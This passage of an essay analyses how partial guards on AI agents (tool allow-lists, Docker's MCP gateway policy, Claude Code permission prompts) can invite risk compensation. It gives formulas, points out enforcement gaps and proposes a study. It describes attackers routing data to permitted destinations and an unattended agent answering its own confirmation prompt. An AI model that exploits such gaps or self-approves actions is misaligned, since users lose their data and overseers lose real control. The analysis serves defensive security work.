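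Some users respond to the prompts by writing their own allow-lists. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules permit an interpreter, as `Bash(python:*)` does. That rule permits almost anything, because Python can run almost any code, but it looks narrow because it names only one program. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores such rules.

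Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still oversee it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They may have been watching for trouble instead of answering every prompt. Watching helps only with harm that a person can notice and stop in time, so it can't stop an e-mail that the server has already sent.

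### How much extra exposure cancels a guard

A simple calculation shows how much risk compensation a guard can tolerate. Let *L* be the expected monthly loss without the guard, meaning the cost of each possible incident multiplied by its probability, all added together. A guard that removes a share *r* leaves a loss of (1 − *r*)*L*. If people then increase the agent's exposure by a factor of *k*, and loss grows in proportion, the expected loss becomes *k*(1 − *r*)*L*. The guard stops helping when this exceeds *L*, which happens when:

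*k* > 1/(1 − *r*)

A destination allow-list stopped 71 of 91 leaking tools in the germline-execution tests. If those tools represented all of an office's risk, *r* would be 0.78, and exposure could grow about 4.5 times before the list stopped helping. With equal risk per mailbox, that would mean extending the office's assistant from two mailboxes to nine.

Attackers who learn about the list can send data to a permitted destination instead, which lowers *r*.

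| Illustration | Share of loss removed | Growth in exposure that cancels the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers behave as in the test | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
| Half of the blocked attackers adapt | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| Nine in ten of them adapt | 0.08 | 1.1 times |

In the last row, a 10% increase in exposure is enough to cancel the list's benefit. The office might never notice, because its log would still show the list blocking the attackers who had not adapted.

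Exposure also rarely grows by the same amount with each new connection. Connecting nine similar mailboxes may be a reasonable use of the extra safety, but a single connection to payroll could multiply the possible loss by far more than 4.5.

The calculation ignores the benefits of the extra access. An office may reasonably accept the same risk as before for an assistant that does four times as much work, but it would be a mistake to do so believing that the risk had fallen. The office would then need to know whether its estimate of *r* came from attackers who had tried to get around the guard.

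### Guards that are off

A guard that isn't running removes no risk, so any access that people grant because of it only adds risk. For example, Docker's gateway refuses every server registration and tool call that no rule permits, but only if policy enforcement is active for the user. Otherwise, Docker states that the gateway permits MCP activity without evaluating the policy.

The gateway could block a forbidden tool for one employee and allow it for another who uses the same assistant. An administrator who tests the policy from a covered account will see the gateway refuse the tool and may assume that everyone has the same protection. The employee without enforcement has no reason to report a problem, because none of their tools are blocked.

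Docker documents this clearly, and an organisation may want to introduce a policy one team at a time. The page doesn't show how many organisations have users without active enforcement. It does describe some other gaps that an administrator could overlook:

- A rule against registering a server doesn't affect servers that developers have already registered. The administrator needs separate rules for using them, under every name that developers gave them.
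- Local servers run on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox that contains the agent.
- A confirmation prompt names the server or gateway tool and gives a reason, but it omits the raw inputs. A person asked to confirm `send` might not see the recipient.
- An agent that runs without a person can answer the confirmation prompt by itself.

Because of the last gap, a policy could appear to require human approval when no human was involved. Docker recommends a rule that outright forbids any action that must never happen.

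Other guards leave similar gaps, such as a signature check left in warn-only mode or GitHub's older registry control, which matches only names and IDs. Users can also turn guards off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A company that relies on those prompts may lack that protection in a quarter of its sessions without realizing it.

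### Postponing the stronger fix

An organisation with a working allow-list may feel less pressure to require signatures or sandbox its local servers, and so may delay doing either. None of the studies above measures this delay, so the argument rests mostly on plausibility. The padlock is a loose parallel, since seven years passed between Google's redesign and its decision to replace the icon. But Google also had to wait until most websites used HTTPS, and nothing shows that the redesign caused the delay.

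Suppose a stronger method, which removes a share *s* of expected loss, will become available in *T* months. The organisation would adopt it as soon as it could if it had no partial guard, but because it has one, it waits another *D* months.

During the first *T* months, the partial guard saves *rT* months' worth of the original loss. During the delay, the organisation removes only *r* of the loss when it could have removed *s*, which costs it *s* − *r* for each month. Ignoring the guard's own cost, the guard becomes a net loss when:

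*D* > *rT*/(*s* − *r*)

For example, if the guard removes half the loss, the stronger method removes 90%, and the stronger method is 12 months away, the limit on the delay is 0.5 × 12/(0.9 − 0.5), or 15 months. The partial guard would do more harm than good only if the organisation adopted the stronger method after month 27, when it could have done so in month 12.

| Illustration | *r* | *s* | *T* | Longest delay before a net loss |
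|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guard, stronger method a year away | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12 months | 15 months |
| The same, after attackers adapt | 0.25 | 0.9 | 12 months | 4.6 months |
| Useful guard, stronger method due soon | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 months | 5 months |

The third row roughly fits the period between late November 2026 and the next MCP specification at the end of March 2027. If that version included signed tool definitions, which nobody has promised, an organisation that waited for the following release six months later would lose more than its allow-list had saved in the meantime. For local packages, Sigstore already works, so *T* is close to zero wherever the publisher signs, and an organisation that relies on the name of a signed package has little reason to wait.

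The argument is much weaker for remote servers. Hardware attestation for the mail provider's code may be years away, so *T* is large and an allow-list can save a great deal before any delay matters.

A single office also has little influence on when the stronger method arrives, because publishers and the protocol's maintainers decide that. The larger concern is that if most customers accept unsigned servers as long as they are on a list, publishers have less reason to start signing. But an organisation with an allow-list knows which servers it uses, so it can ask their publishers for signatures. An allow-list could therefore lead to the stronger method arriving sooner, in which case *D* could be negative.

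### Whether the fault lies in overclaiming

Supporters of simple rules can accept all four mechanisms and still defend the rules. A tool list that blocks `delete` does what it should. If a manager then connects payroll to the assistant, the fault lies with whoever said the list made the assistant secure. On this view, the office should correct that claim and keep the list.

The reply is convincing about the guard itself. The padlock also did its technical job throughout, and Google kept HTTPS when it removed the misleading icon. But the reply depends on an accurate description changing what people do, and the evidence for that is mixed. The reply's supporters would have to show that practical remedies work.

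The simplest remedy is to write down what the guard does not cover. For the office's mail server, the statement could be short:

```
Mail server: approved November 2026, expires 30 April 2027
The host refuses: every tool except search, draft and send
Nobody has checked: the code the provider runs, or what it keeps
The host does not inspect: the contents of outgoing messages
Last refusal test: (date, account and tool)
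```

This would help an administrator or manager deciding whether to connect payroll, but it would probably do little for an employee in the middle of a task. Most people still did not understand the padlock after Google redesigned it. Knowing about a risk also wasn't enough to make the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

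Regular refusal tests are a better remedy for guards that are off, because they don't depend on anyone reading a document. Every day, a script could try to connect to an unlisted test server and call a forbidden tool from each employee's account. If either attempt succeeded, the script would alert the administrator that Docker's gateway wasn't enforcing the policy for that account. A year of refusals could still mislead people, because it would show that the list blocks forbidden tools but not whether data leaks through permitted ones.

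The office could also require a manager who wants to grant a new permission to name the harm it makes possible and the guard that blocks that harm. The allow-list would not justify connecting payroll, because it doesn't limit what the agent sends to a permitted server. A stricter rule would bar the office from granting any new permission because of a partial guard. That would prevent the most obvious form of risk compensation, since the manager would have to justify connecting payroll as if the allow-list didn't exist, but it is too strict. People often install guards so that they can use an agent for more tasks, and confinement to a single folder is a good reason to let an agent edit files in that folder.

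The rule also can't control how carefully an employee reads messages before approving them, and the employee may start approving them faster without asking for any new permission. Software limits are more reliable here. For example, Claude Code ignores very broad allow-rules in its automatic mode.

The remedy for postponement is to set a date for replacing the partial guard. The office's entry for the mail server already has one, but an administrator could still renew the entry every spring without reviewing it. The office could require each renewal to record whether the publisher now signs its tools, and ask a second person to approve the renewal if the office still isn't checking the signatures. If no replacement exists, as with the provider's running code, the date can only prompt a review.

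The overclaiming reply is therefore most convincing where the office can have software enforce an accurate description, as with refusal tests and expiry dates, and least convincing where it can only tell busy people to be careful.

### A study that could settle the dispute

Researchers would need to separate the effect of an allow-list from the effect of believing in one. They could recruit teams from many organisations and give each an assistant in an isolated copy of its normal working environment. The copy would contain realistic files and messages, and the researchers would plant harmless attacks in it. They would then randomly assign each team to one of six conditions:

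| What the team hears | Allow-list on | Allow-list off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a guard | Measures the list's own protection | Gives the baseline |
| An accurate statement of what the list covers | Tests the overclaiming reply | Measures the effect of belief alone |
| A claim that the assistant is "approved and secure" | Tests ordinary marketing | Measures the effect of overclaiming alone |

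Two of the conditions involve telling people that a guard is on when it isn't. An ethics board might accept this in an isolated copy, where no real data could leak, if the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

The study would record which mailboxes, folders and permissions each team gave the assistant, how often people approved the planted harmful requests, and how much simulated loss resulted. It should last several months, because the habits that matter may take longer to form than Yan's 11-minute session. The attackers should know the allow-list and be able to adapt to it.

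It would also need many participants. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action approved 40% of harmful requests. To detect a rise to 50% with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each condition. Members of a team influence one another, so the real number would be higher.

The top row of the table would provide an estimate of *r*, the share of loss that the list removes when nobody knows about it. The change in access between the top row and the others would give *k*. If *k* stayed below 1/(1 − *r*) even against adaptive attackers, the critics would be wrong about risk compensation in the settings studied. If an accurate statement kept *k* low and the marketing claim did not, the supporters would be right that overclaiming is the problem. But if teams expanded access just as much after reading the accurate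 statement, better descriptions would not be enough.

Measuring postponement would require a separate, longer study. Researchers could help one group of organisations introduce allow-lists with expiry dates and a second group introduce them without dates, while leaving a third group to its existing practice for now. Two years later, they would count how many local servers in each group ran only after a signature check. If the third group had adopted signature checks fastest, allow-lists would have delayed the stronger fix, and the delay in months could go into the second formula.
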